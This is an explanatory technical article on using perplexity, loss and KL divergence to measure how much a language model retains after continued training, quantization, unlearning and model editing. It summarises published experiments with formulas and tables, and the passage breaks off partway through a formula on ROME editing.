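# Perplexity as a measure of what a language model retains, and what it misses in assistants, reasoning models and agents

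## What retention is and how perplexity measures it

Retention is how much of its earlier ability or behaviour a language model keeps after someone modifies it, and the opposite is forgetting. Developers often modify finished models to teach them new material, shrink them to fit cheaper machines, or remove something they should not contain. They test whether each change worked, but that test rarely shows what else changed. For that, they need a second measurement. The simplest is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text kept out of its training. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced it in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech-recognition tasks.

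*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a small open model that already worked as an assistant, and trained it on facts about 200 invented authors, with twenty questions and answers for each. Its accuracy on held-out questions about the authors rose from 53.5 to 83.5 percent. The same training lowered its score by 19.6 points on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and by 9.4 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When the researchers took smaller training steps on the batches that the model predicted badly, it reached 83.3 percent on the authors and its MMLU score fell by only 0.8 points. A test on the authors alone would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

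### What developers change, and in which models

Six kinds of modification matter here. Further training, or continued pretraining, trains the model to predict the next token in new text. (A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, a word or part of one.) Fine-tuning trains the model on a narrower set of examples, often requests paired with answers. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which can shrink Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, from 15 gibibytes to 6 or even 3. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, and editing is meant to replace a particular fact. Some forgetting is intended in unlearning, so retention there concerns everything outside the target.

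The models also differ, mainly in how developers train them. A base model learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes two stages that usually follow. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests with suitable responses. Alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one accepted and one rejected, and trains the model towards the accepted one. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the familiar assistant. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long line of reasoning before its answer. An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading what they return.

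These types of model often develop from the same earlier model. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose base goes through pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how two models are then trained from the 7-billion-parameter base. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, is fine-tuned on reasoning text, then goes through preference training on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with rewards that a program can verify. Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model after its fine-tuning stage and continues on about 2.2 million examples that include function calls and leave out the reasoning traces. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) therefore counts the first round of reasoning training as part of the shared base. An ordinary assistant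 can thus be a modified reasoning model, which raises the question of how much of the reasoning it retains.

Only base models are trained directly for what perplexity measures on ordinary text. Instruction tuning also minimises prediction error, but usually only on the assistant's responses, and reinforcement learning rewards outcomes rather than the prediction of a fixed text. A rise in perplexity after such training may therefore mean little. The documentation page *Perplexity* for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, notes that fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity even though people rate their output more highly.

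### Loss and perplexity

Given a text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score a text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithm, changes the sign and averages over the text. The result is the loss:

> L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens scored and xᵢ is the token at position i. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

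> perplexity = exp(L)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. A modification then lowers only the third probability, to 0.25.

| Token | Probability before | −log p before | Probability after | −log p after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.125 | 2.079 |
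| Loss (average) | | 1.213 | | 1.386 |
| Perplexity | | 3.36 | | 4.00 |

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. In *Language Models*, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) describe perplexity as an average "branch factor", or roughly how many words the model is effectively choosing among. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises treating that only as an intuition, and the table shows why. After the change, the perplexity is exactly 4, but only two of the four tokens have a probability of 0.25. The other two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for perfect prediction. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a perplexity of V.

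Averaging makes perplexity stable but less sensitive to changes in single tokens. Halving one probability raised perplexity by 19 percent in a text of four tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it would raise perplexity by only 0.07 percent, whether the token was a comma or the one digit on which an answer depended. A gain on one token can also hide a loss on another. If the fourth token's probability had risen from 0.125 to 0.25 while the third's fell from 0.5 to 0.25, perplexity would have stayed at 3.36.

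### Forgetting as a difference in loss

To measure forgetting, the tester scores the same held-out text with the model before and after the modification and subtracts:

> forgetting = L(after) − L(before)

In the example, the difference is 1.386 − 1.213, or 0.173. It is positive if the model now predicts the text worse and negative if it predicts the text better. The exponential of the difference is the ratio of the two perplexities, here 1.19. Prashant and colleagues define forgetting at each training step as this difference, so the steps add up to the total. They derive a limit on the rise in loss on old material, but in their experiments they report changes in benchmark accuracy. Connecting the two requires assuming that changes in loss correspond to changes in accuracy, and much of the evidence on retention depends on how well that assumption holds.

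Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, start from a different idea: forgetting is a change in a model's outputs on the kind of data it handled before. The natural measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With p for the original model's probabilities and q for the modified model's, it is

> KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero when the two models agree on everything and positive otherwise.

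The two definitions meet if the test text comes from the original model itself. Let E stand for the average over texts drawn from p. The expected rise in loss, counted over the whole text, is then

> E(−log q(x)) − E(−log p(x)) = E(log p(x) − log q(x)) = KL(p‖q)

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token figures. The original model's term does not depend on the modified model, so lowering the modified model's loss on text sampled from the original is, on average, equivalent to lowering the KL divergence. Marek and colleagues use this equivalence in training.

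Real test text comes from people, though, and follows some other distribution r. The expected difference in loss then becomes

> KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p)

which shows how much further the modified model is from the text's true source than the original was. It can be zero or negative even when the two models differ a good deal. Suppose that in some context the original gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the modified model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.11. If the text in fact continues with A, the loss does not move. If it continues with B, the loss falls by 0.47, and if with C, it rises by 0.92. Averaged in the original model's own proportions, the three changes come to 0.11; other proportions generally give a different figure.

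How much the change in loss differs from the KL divergence depends on the size of the damage. The llama.cpp page reports both measures for Llama 3 8B on a test set of Wikipedia text. Heavy quantization, to about 3 gibibytes, raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.75. The logarithm of that ratio, which is the change in loss, is 0.448, and the KL divergence is 0.445. With light quantization, to about 6 gibibytes, the log ratio was 0.0035 and the KL divergence was 0.0055, more than 50% larger. (Rounding in the original model's stored probabilities produces a divergence of about 0.0006 by itself, too little to explain the gap.) The likely reason is that increases and decreases in token probability offset each other in the average loss, while KL divergence counts changes in both directions. Under light quantization, the worst-hit 1% of tokens lost at least 6.8 percentage points of probability and the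 most improved 1% gained at least 6.4, so the changes nearly cancelled in the average. Under heavy quantization, the corresponding figures were 87 and 26.

Marek and colleagues found a case in which the choice between KL divergence and ordinary loss mattered much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and added a penalty meant to preserve its general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so in one variant they computed the penalty on substitute text from Olmo 3's data. Penalising KL divergence on that text almost eliminated the drop on three knowledge benchmarks, while penalising ordinary loss made the drop worse than using no penalty. They suggest that the loss penalty pushed the model to learn a new distribution, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions close to the original model's.

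The derivation above relates KL divergence to loss on the same text, so it doesn't guarantee that divergence on new material predicts forgetting of old material. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the *new* task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets of old tasks. In a small image-labelling experiment, the same curve related forgetting to divergence for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea on two assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one training set, larger divergence went with more forgetting of instruction-following and mathematics. On another, which used biomedical questions, larger divergence went with less forgetting of instruction-following. Each correlation rests on only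 six models, so neither result is firm.

### Scoring a supplied text and writing a new one

Loss and its exponential, perplexity, are both computed on text the tester supplies. At every position the model receives the true preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing when it is done in training. In use, a model picks a token, adds it to the context and predicts the next one. Take their textbook's question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The tester supplies "Charles" and records the probability of "Darwin". A model answering by itself has to produce "Charles" first, and if it starts with some other name, the high probability of "Darwin" after "Charles" doesn't help it answer.

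Small differences per token can add up over a long answer. Suppose, to simplify, that each token has a 0.1 percent chance of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, and that a modification raises the chance to 0.2 percent. The probability of an acceptable token falls from 0.999 to 0.998, which raises the loss by 0.001 and perplexity by 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that the answer goes wrong somewhere rises from 63 to 86 percent. Real models can correct some mistakes, and their errors are not independent, so the true figures will differ. The loss doesn't measure recovery either, because during scoring the model always continues from the reference text, never from its own mistakes.

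Perplexity can also miss changes in a model's output because it ignores the rule for picking tokens. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a fall in a token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the output completely while raising that token's loss by only 0.04. Later sections call this a flip when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Perplexity ignores the picking rule by design. Serrano and colleagues explain that researchers wanted an evaluation that did not commit them to any particular use of the model. This is sensible for a general-purpose predictor but becomes a limitation when the question is whether a model can still serve a specific use.

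### Conditions for a fair comparison

A before-and-after comparison means something only if the tokenizer, the text and the context window stay the same.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, affects perplexity because loss is averaged per token. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with models that have learned nothing and give every token equal probability. Such a model's loss is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so the model with the smallest vocabulary has the lowest loss. Splitting text into smaller pieces can also make a model look better than it is. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) considers a model tested on a script it has never seen. The tokenizer breaks the text into small pieces, some as small as single bytes, so the total loss is divided by more tokens and perplexity is artificially low. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*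 compares 19 models and reports that tokenization affects measured perplexity by up to 21.6 percent.

A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

> bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) · L / log 2

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this is not neutral either. On English web text, their untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers of equal size differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. The problem mostly disappears when we measure retention, because pruning and quantization normally leave the tokenizer unchanged, as does most fine-tuning, so the scores before and after are divided by the same number of tokens. It returns when a developer enlarges the vocabulary for a new language or compares a modified model with one from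 another family.

Which abilities perplexity can measure depends on the test text. Raschka notes that a low perplexity on news is little evidence of how well a model handles program code. Perplexity will also be far too low on text that leaked into the training data. *Byte Language Models* uses a test set of 18,523 documents taken from the training of Olmo 3, including web pages, books, research papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. These documents are a broad sample of what a base model learns from, but none of the listed sources is a collection of assistant conversations, reasoning traces or tool calls.

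Even the way a document opens can affect the measured loss. Marek and colleagues begin every test sequence with a marker that identifies the collection it comes from. They point out that with a generic start marker, the model would have no cue about which kind of text follows, so the loss would rise even if the model had forgotten nothing. That would be apparent forgetting, a drop in measured performance although the underlying knowledge is still there and easily restored.

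The context window, the stretch of preceding text available for each prediction, has the largest effect of all. *Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) scored Llama 3.2 and Qwen models of several sizes on the same web text with different windows. Widening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens cut measured perplexity by 57 to 62 percent. When the researchers scored whole sequences without cutting them into windows, Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity fell further, from 10.06 at 1,024 tokens to 8.05 at 8,192. All five models improved steadily with length, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama had a worse perplexity than the 1-billion one at every length, which the paper does not explain. For comparison, the llama.cpp page shows that quantizing Llama 3 8B to under a third of its size raised perplexity by about 3 percent. A tester who used a longer window for the compressed model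 than for the original could easily record the compressed model as better.

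## Base models trained further on new text

Perplexity is most reliable when a developer continues training a base model on a new kind of text, such as court decisions or German web pages. The model's task is still to predict the next token, so the tester only has to measure how much worse the model has become at predicting the old kind of text.

### Why the measure suits a base model

Pretraining pushes down the loss on a very large body of text, and held-out loss is the same quantity on documents the model hasn't seen. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, work out what happens to it when the weights move. If Δ is the change in the weights, then for small changes

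> rise in loss ≈ g · Δ + ½ · ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope of the loss at the original weights and H is its curvature. On the model's own pretraining data g is close to zero, because training has already gone about as far downhill as it can. That leaves the curvature term, which is positive for most movements near a minimum, so damage shows up as a rise in loss. On other text g is generally not zero. Further training can then lower the loss by learning that text, which hides some of the forgetting.

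Loss is also a low-noise measurement. A benchmark of 1,000 questions gives 1,000 right-or-wrong results, so at an accuracy near 50 percent its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Loss gives a number for every token. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true error is larger. Comparing the model before and after training on the same text offsets much of this increase, because a token that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

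Measuring loss also leaves the tester fewer choices to make. A base model hasn't learned to answer requests, so its benchmark score depends partly on how the tester words the questions and lays out the options. Measuring loss requires no prompt format, sampled answers or judge. Thede and colleagues add that it requires no assumption about which tasks the new text should improve.

Finally, loss can change even when a benchmark score can't. Marek and colleagues used models of at most 46 million parameters for most of their experiments. Models that small do little better than guess on a test like MMLU, so their scores have almost no room to fall, while their loss can rise by any amount. Loss also shows small changes in larger models. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on Korean. After 40 million tokens, its loss on the kinds of text it had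 been trained on before had risen by 0.044 nats, equivalent to a 4.5 percent rise in perplexity. With a modified training algorithm, the loss rose by 0.011 nats.

### Replay, spare capacity and learning rate

The largest base model that Marek and colleagues built has 205 million parameters. They trained it on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and then on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text. They went through the mathematics several times and stopped when the loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. In some runs they added replay, meaning that they also showed the model text of the old kind:

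> total loss = loss on new text + λ · penalty on replayed text

The researchers set λ to 10, which weights retention heavily, and used a low learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The penalty was either the ordinary loss on the replayed text or the KL divergence from the original model. The replayed text was either real FineWeb-Edu or text generated by the model. To generate text, they froze a copy of the model, gave it only the marker that identifies the collection, and sampled one token at a time according to the copy's probabilities.

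Ordinary further training taught the model the mathematics but caused substantial forgetting of FineWeb-Edu. Training with the KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and the penalty worked about as well with text the model wrote itself as with real text. The ordinary-loss penalty was slightly less effective. LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them, learned less than ordinary training and forgot more.

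A smaller experiment supports the result with a different measure, the accuracy of the model's answers. A 2-million-parameter model learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, it completely forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When it replayed examples that it had generated before each new task, it forgot nothing.

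Marek and colleagues attribute the forgetting that persists despite replay to limited capacity. Earlier studies estimate that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold perhaps 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, and then on Spanish with the KL penalty. It could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had spare capacity and improved in Spanish without getting worse in English.

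They then varied the strength of the penalty and trained each model to reach the same loss in Spanish. Every model reached it with a weak penalty, but forgot severely. When the penalty was strong, the models that were small or had been trained on a lot of text failed to reach the target within 100 passes over the data. This matters for released models because developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one for a long time, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

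There is weaker evidence for the same pattern in models of ordinary size. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Except for Llama 3.1 8B, models originally trained on more tokens per parameter gained less on questions about recent news. The models also differ in data and design, so saturation is only one possible cause.

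The same experiment shows how much forgetting depends on the new text. Across thirteen standard tests, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.01, and five of the six models improved on questions about events before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to overlap. Between 60 and 70 percent of the web addresses in the new collections had already appeared in an earlier one, so the training included a lot of unplanned replay.

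A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Marek and colleagues find how many tokens of pretraining would have produced the model's current loss. Suppose the loss was 3.20 nats after 9 billion tokens and 3.19 after 10 billion. If further training raises it from 3.19 back to 3.20, the model has lost the equivalent of its last billion tokens, or 10 percent of its pretraining. Loss falls more slowly as pretraining goes on, so the same 0.01 nats corresponds to more tokens in a model that has trained for longer. The equivalence holds only for the average. A model that has seen 10 percent less text is probably a little worse at most things, while a model with the same loss after further training may have lost one subject and kept the rest.

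The researchers used this scale to compare models of many sizes after training them on mathematics to a fixed loss. Without replay, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started from the same pretraining loss. The KL penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size and had a much bigger effect than model size did.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models at different rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 nats on English, then trained them on Spanish until they reached 3.2 nats there too. Because all the models had reached the same loss in each language, any difference in their final English loss was a difference in forgetting. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate afterwards preserved the most English. But lowering the rate further soon stopped helping, and each halving doubled the number of steps.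 Mixing replayed text into each batch allowed a high rate with little forgetting, so the model reached the Spanish target sooner.

The models are small and learn one new thing at a time, and the researchers infer capacity from size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. Replay also worked at a somewhat larger scale, in the 205-million-parameter run and in their experiment on an instruction-tuned model with a billion parameters, but the results on saturation come only from the smaller models.

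### Forgetting across several kinds of text

Han and colleagues worked with much larger models. They measure forgetting as the average rise in loss over several kinds of text:

> forgetting = (1/n) · Σ ( L_after(d) − L_before(d) )

where d runs over the n kinds. Their main experiment trained eight models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay, and the old kinds of text were English and program code. Five of the models belong to Pythia, a family whose training data is public, so the researchers could test it on samples of what it had learned from. The table gives the rise in loss, the factor by which perplexity grew, and the rise after a change to the training algorithm that I explain below.

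| Model | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by | Rise with modified training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 1.448 | 4.25 | 0.388 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.664 | 1.94 | 0.373 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 | 1.60 | 0.261 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.109 | 1.12 | 0.044 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.101 | 1.11 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.629 | 1.88 | 0.202 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.361 | 1.43 | 0.187 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 | 3.12 | 0.689 |

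Larger Pythia models forgot less, but size may not be the reason. Every model received the same 40 million tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter, and the two largest also trained at a lower learning rate than the 410M and 1.4B models. Han and colleagues argue that size only delays forgetting. In longer runs, forgetting grew between 40 and 160 million tokens, from 0.238 to 0.305 nats in the 6.9B model and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats in the 12B model. But nearly all of that growth came before 120 million tokens, and both curves were flat or falling after that.

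To find where the forgetting came from, the researchers repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. If forgetting fell, that group had carried part of it. They did this only for the six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The group that mattered most consistently without affecting what the model learned was in the output embeddings, the final weights that turn the model's internal state into a score for each token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row there. In five of the six models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to tokens that are rare in Korean text, removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4 to 12.3 percent. (Pythia 160M showed the same pattern only at a lower learning rate.)

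The explanation starts with how a model learns from a token. Training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text therefore only ever moves down. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the training algorithm, sets the step for each weight by

> step = η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, √v̂ is its typical size and ε is a small constant. If tiny pushes always point the same way, m̂ and √v̂ are about equal, and the weight moves at almost the full learning rate. Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone, which cut the typical output weight's step to less than a thousandth. This is the modified training in the table. It removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in every model except Pythia 160M, where it removed 73 percent at a reduced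 learning rate.

Removing the shared downward drift in the scores of English words after training recovered at most 4.6 percent of the forgetting in the three models tested. The test checked whether the forgetting was only apparent, with the model's English intact and the scores of all English words simply lowered. The proposed explanation for the small recovery is that other changes in the same weights had already compensated for the drift, so removing it later upset the new balance.

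The paper's subtitle places forgetting in the output embeddings, which is broader than these results support. In most of the models, at least half of the forgetting remained after the researchers froze those weights. The location of the forgetting also changed when the new text used familiar words. On English instruction data, freezing the output embeddings removed between 0.3 and 11.6 percent of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers in the model's body removed 28 to 45 percent but also reduced learning somewhat.

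Loss can measure one trained model to within a few thousandths of a nat, but another run of the same training procedure may give a very different result. In six runs of Pythia 410M on Korean that differed only in their random seed, the modified training removed between 4.6 and 46.6 percent of the forgetting.

Han and colleagues checked whether loss agreed with ability on five standard tests of word prediction, common sense and elementary science, using Pythia models trained on mathematics with 1 percent replay. In the 1.4B model, the modified training reduced the rise in loss by 49.1 percent and the drop in average accuracy by 49.0 percent. In the 6.9B model, the reductions were 73.9 and 83.6 percent, and the researchers conclude that loss may understate the benefit. But much of the 83.6 percent reduction comes from one test, LAMBADA, on which the modified model scored 4 points higher than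 the original. On the other four tests, the modified training reduced the drop in accuracy by only 55 percent. Both loss and accuracy showed a benefit in both models, but the 6.9B result doesn't establish which showed the larger one.

### Loss beside tests of ability

Thede and colleagues compared loss with ability across many more versions of the same models. They trained base models on about 12 billion tokens, either of legal text or of German with varying amounts of replay, and measured retention in two ways. Their loss measure compares each source of old text before and after training, and counts an improvement as zero:

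> forgetting = Σ wₛ · max( 0, L_after(s) − L_before(s) )

Here wₛ is the share of source s in the old data. The cap stops a gain on one source from cancelling a loss on another. With equal weights, if English gets worse by 0.10 nats and code gets better by 0.04, the plain average loss is 0.03 nats and the capped average is 0.05. Gains and losses also cancel in benchmark averages. In the experiment by Öncel and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on true-or-false questions about older events fell by only 0.3 points, but 8.5 percent of its answers flipped from right to wrong and 8.2 percent from wrong to right. Some of those flips presumably came from guessing.

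Thede and colleagues measured ability with multiple-choice tests that a base model can take without having learned to follow instructions. The tests cover factual knowledge, reasoning, common sense, and use of several languages. The researchers averaged the drop in accuracy over these four groups, again counting gains as zero. The table shows their results for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open model from Nvidia, after training on legal text. The weights of each "merged" model are a weighted average of the original model's weights and those of the model trained without replay.

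| Version | Rise in loss (nats) | Accuracy points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| 50% replay | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Merged, 80% new | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| Merged, 60% new | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| Merged, 40% new | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Merged, 20% new | 0.038 | 0.0 |

Among the models trained with different amounts of replay, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by ability, and the same is true among the merged models. But across the two methods, a given rise in loss didn't correspond to a fixed drop in ability, even for one base model tested on its own kind of pretraining data. A merged model whose loss rose by 0.135 nats lost half a point of accuracy, while a replay model whose loss rose by 0.125 nats lost 6.7 points. The merged model that lost about as much accuracy as that replay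 model had a rise in loss three times as large. One possible reason is that merging makes a model less confident in general without changing which option it ranks highest, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Replay on Demand uses loss to decide what to train on. It first trains a specialist model on the new text alone. It then scores each passage by how much worse the current model predicts it than a reference model does. The reference is the specialist for new passages and the original model for old ones. The passages with the highest scores go into the next batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so old passages score zero and it trains mostly on new text. By the end, old text makes up 19 to 32 percent of the batches. On legal text, the model learned the same amount as with 10 percent replay, with a smaller rise in loss and a smaller drop in accuracy. In the German run,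 the method replayed the most vulnerable web sources at up to 2.1 times their normal share and mathematics textbooks at less than their normal share. A benchmark could not guide training this way because it doesn't score individual passages of old text.

Loss and accuracy agreed less closely for Qwen3.5, whose pretraining data is not public. Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute, both for replay and for testing. After German training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen's loss rose less with Replay on Demand than with 17 percent fixed replay (0.028 against 0.035 nats), but its accuracy fell more (6.1 points against 5.2). The 4-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Most of the difference in accuracy was in reasoning and mathematics. The slope term in the formula near the start of this section may explain this, since a model can lower its loss on substitute text partly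 by learning that text.

The researchers support this by noting that Qwen started with a higher loss than Nemotron on the substitute text (1.02 against 0.90 nats in the German experiment). That comparison is weak because the two models use different tokenizers. The researchers also ran each setting only once and caution against reading much into small differences, although the reversal appeared at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

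### A model that answers prose with code

A rise in perplexity can correctly indicate a problem without showing what the problem is. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) proposes a new architecture meant to prevent forgetting but does not include its design, code or training logs, so nobody can check the claims. The paper's baseline, an ordinary model, is still informative. It had the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B but started from random weights, and it trained on about 500 million tokens each of prose, Python and mathematics, in that order.

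After the Python stage, Ganguli gave the model the prompt "The history of artificial intelligence began in". It continued with lines formatted as code comments, then import statements and a function definition. Two smaller baselines, based on GPT-2 Medium, wrote a few words or sentences of prose, then switched to code or a software licence.

The 8-billion-parameter baseline's perplexity on prose rose from 33.23 to 50.41, or 52 percent, so the tester would have known something was wrong. But Pythia 1.4B's perplexity rose by 60 percent after its Korean training, and we can't tell from either number whether a model has become somewhat worse at prose or has stopped writing it.

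This is probably partly because perplexity is measured on real prose, not on the model's own output. If a model has a 2 percent chance of switching to code at each token, its loss on prose rises by only 0.02 nats per token, but 64 percent of its 50-token continuations would switch at some point.

The evidence for the switch is thin, consisting of a few samples that Ganguli labelled by hand, and the large baseline had seen far too little text to count as a normal pretrained model. However, a summary table lists the same failure for GPT-2 Medium models that started from released weights. Ganguli's forgetting figures also imply that the large baseline's perplexity on prose fell back to about 36.8 after the mathematics stage, although it had received no more of the original prose. The ordinary English in mathematical web pages may have restored the old ability or taught it again. The perplexity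 doesn't show which happened, or whether the model had gone back to answering prose with prose.

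## Unlearning and model editing

Unlearning removes chosen content from a model, such as private data or hazardous biology, and model editing replaces a stored fact, such as who leads a country. Unlearning is often meant to raise perplexity on the removed text, so testers have to look for damage elsewhere.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the "forget set", the text that the developer wants to remove. Many other methods also train on a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle well. After an edit, developers usually check that the model gives the new answer, even when they rephrase the question. They also check that its answers to a sample of unrelated questions stay the same, a property called locality.

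A model can pass such checks and still have lost the ability to answer many harmless questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model after unlearning aimed at hazardous biology. Its accuracy on MMLU had fallen only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent. The researchers asked it 105 harmless questions built from keywords in the removed text. A judge model gave the lowest possible score to 45.7 percent of its answers and to none of the original model's. An automated search found 75 more questions, and 98.7 percent of the answers to those got the lowest score. The search kept only questions on which the model had failed, so that figure doesn't show how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

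### An alarm for collapse after editing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single edit can ruin a model. They used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix, to edit the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model wrote incoherent text and scored little better than chance on three standard tests. Running benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so they proposed using perplexity as a quicker way to detect such damage.

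To check the idea, they used various editing methods to produce versions of three models at 23 levels of perplexity, from the original's level up to about 50,000. The rank correlation between perplexity and performance had a magnitude of 0.85 to 1.00 on the three tests used for all the models, and 0.59 to 0.90 on three others used only for Llama 2 7B. The weaker correlations came from two question-answering tests on which scores reached zero early and could not fall further.

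These results are good evidence that perplexity detects severe damage, but they provide little evidence about small changes. Most of the perplexity levels were about 50 apart, so even the least damaged Llama 2 7B had roughly twice the original's perplexity. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes.

They then applied ROME separately to each of about 20,000 invented facts and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. GPT-J collapsed 85 times, GPT-2 XL 77 times and Llama 2 7B 21 times. Failures this rare are easy to miss in an average or a small sample. Locality scores also missed them. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but got a perfect locality score. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters to Toronto, scored zero on locality but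 left the model's perplexity and common-sense accuracy almost unchanged.

The threshold of 1,000 is too high to catch all serious damage. The table shows Llama 2 7B after 107 edits in a row. The "hard" edits each caused at least one model to collapse when applied alone. MEMIT is related to ROME but spreads each change over several layers.

| Version | Perplexity | Common sense (PIQA, %) | Word prediction (LAMBADA, %) | Factual questions (Natural Questions, %) |
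| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 37.25 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary edits | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT, ordinary edits | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary edits | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard edits | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the ordinary MEMIT edits, the model could answer almost none of the factual questions, yet its perplexity was a tenth of the threshold. That was still 2.7 times the original model's perplexity, so a tester who compared the two would have seen the increase.

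### What later work on editing added

Later research explained the sudden collapses. ROME treats a layer of the network as a store in which a key, representing the subject, retrieves a value, representing the fact. To make key k retrieve a new value v, it adds this to the weight matrix W:

> Δ = (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

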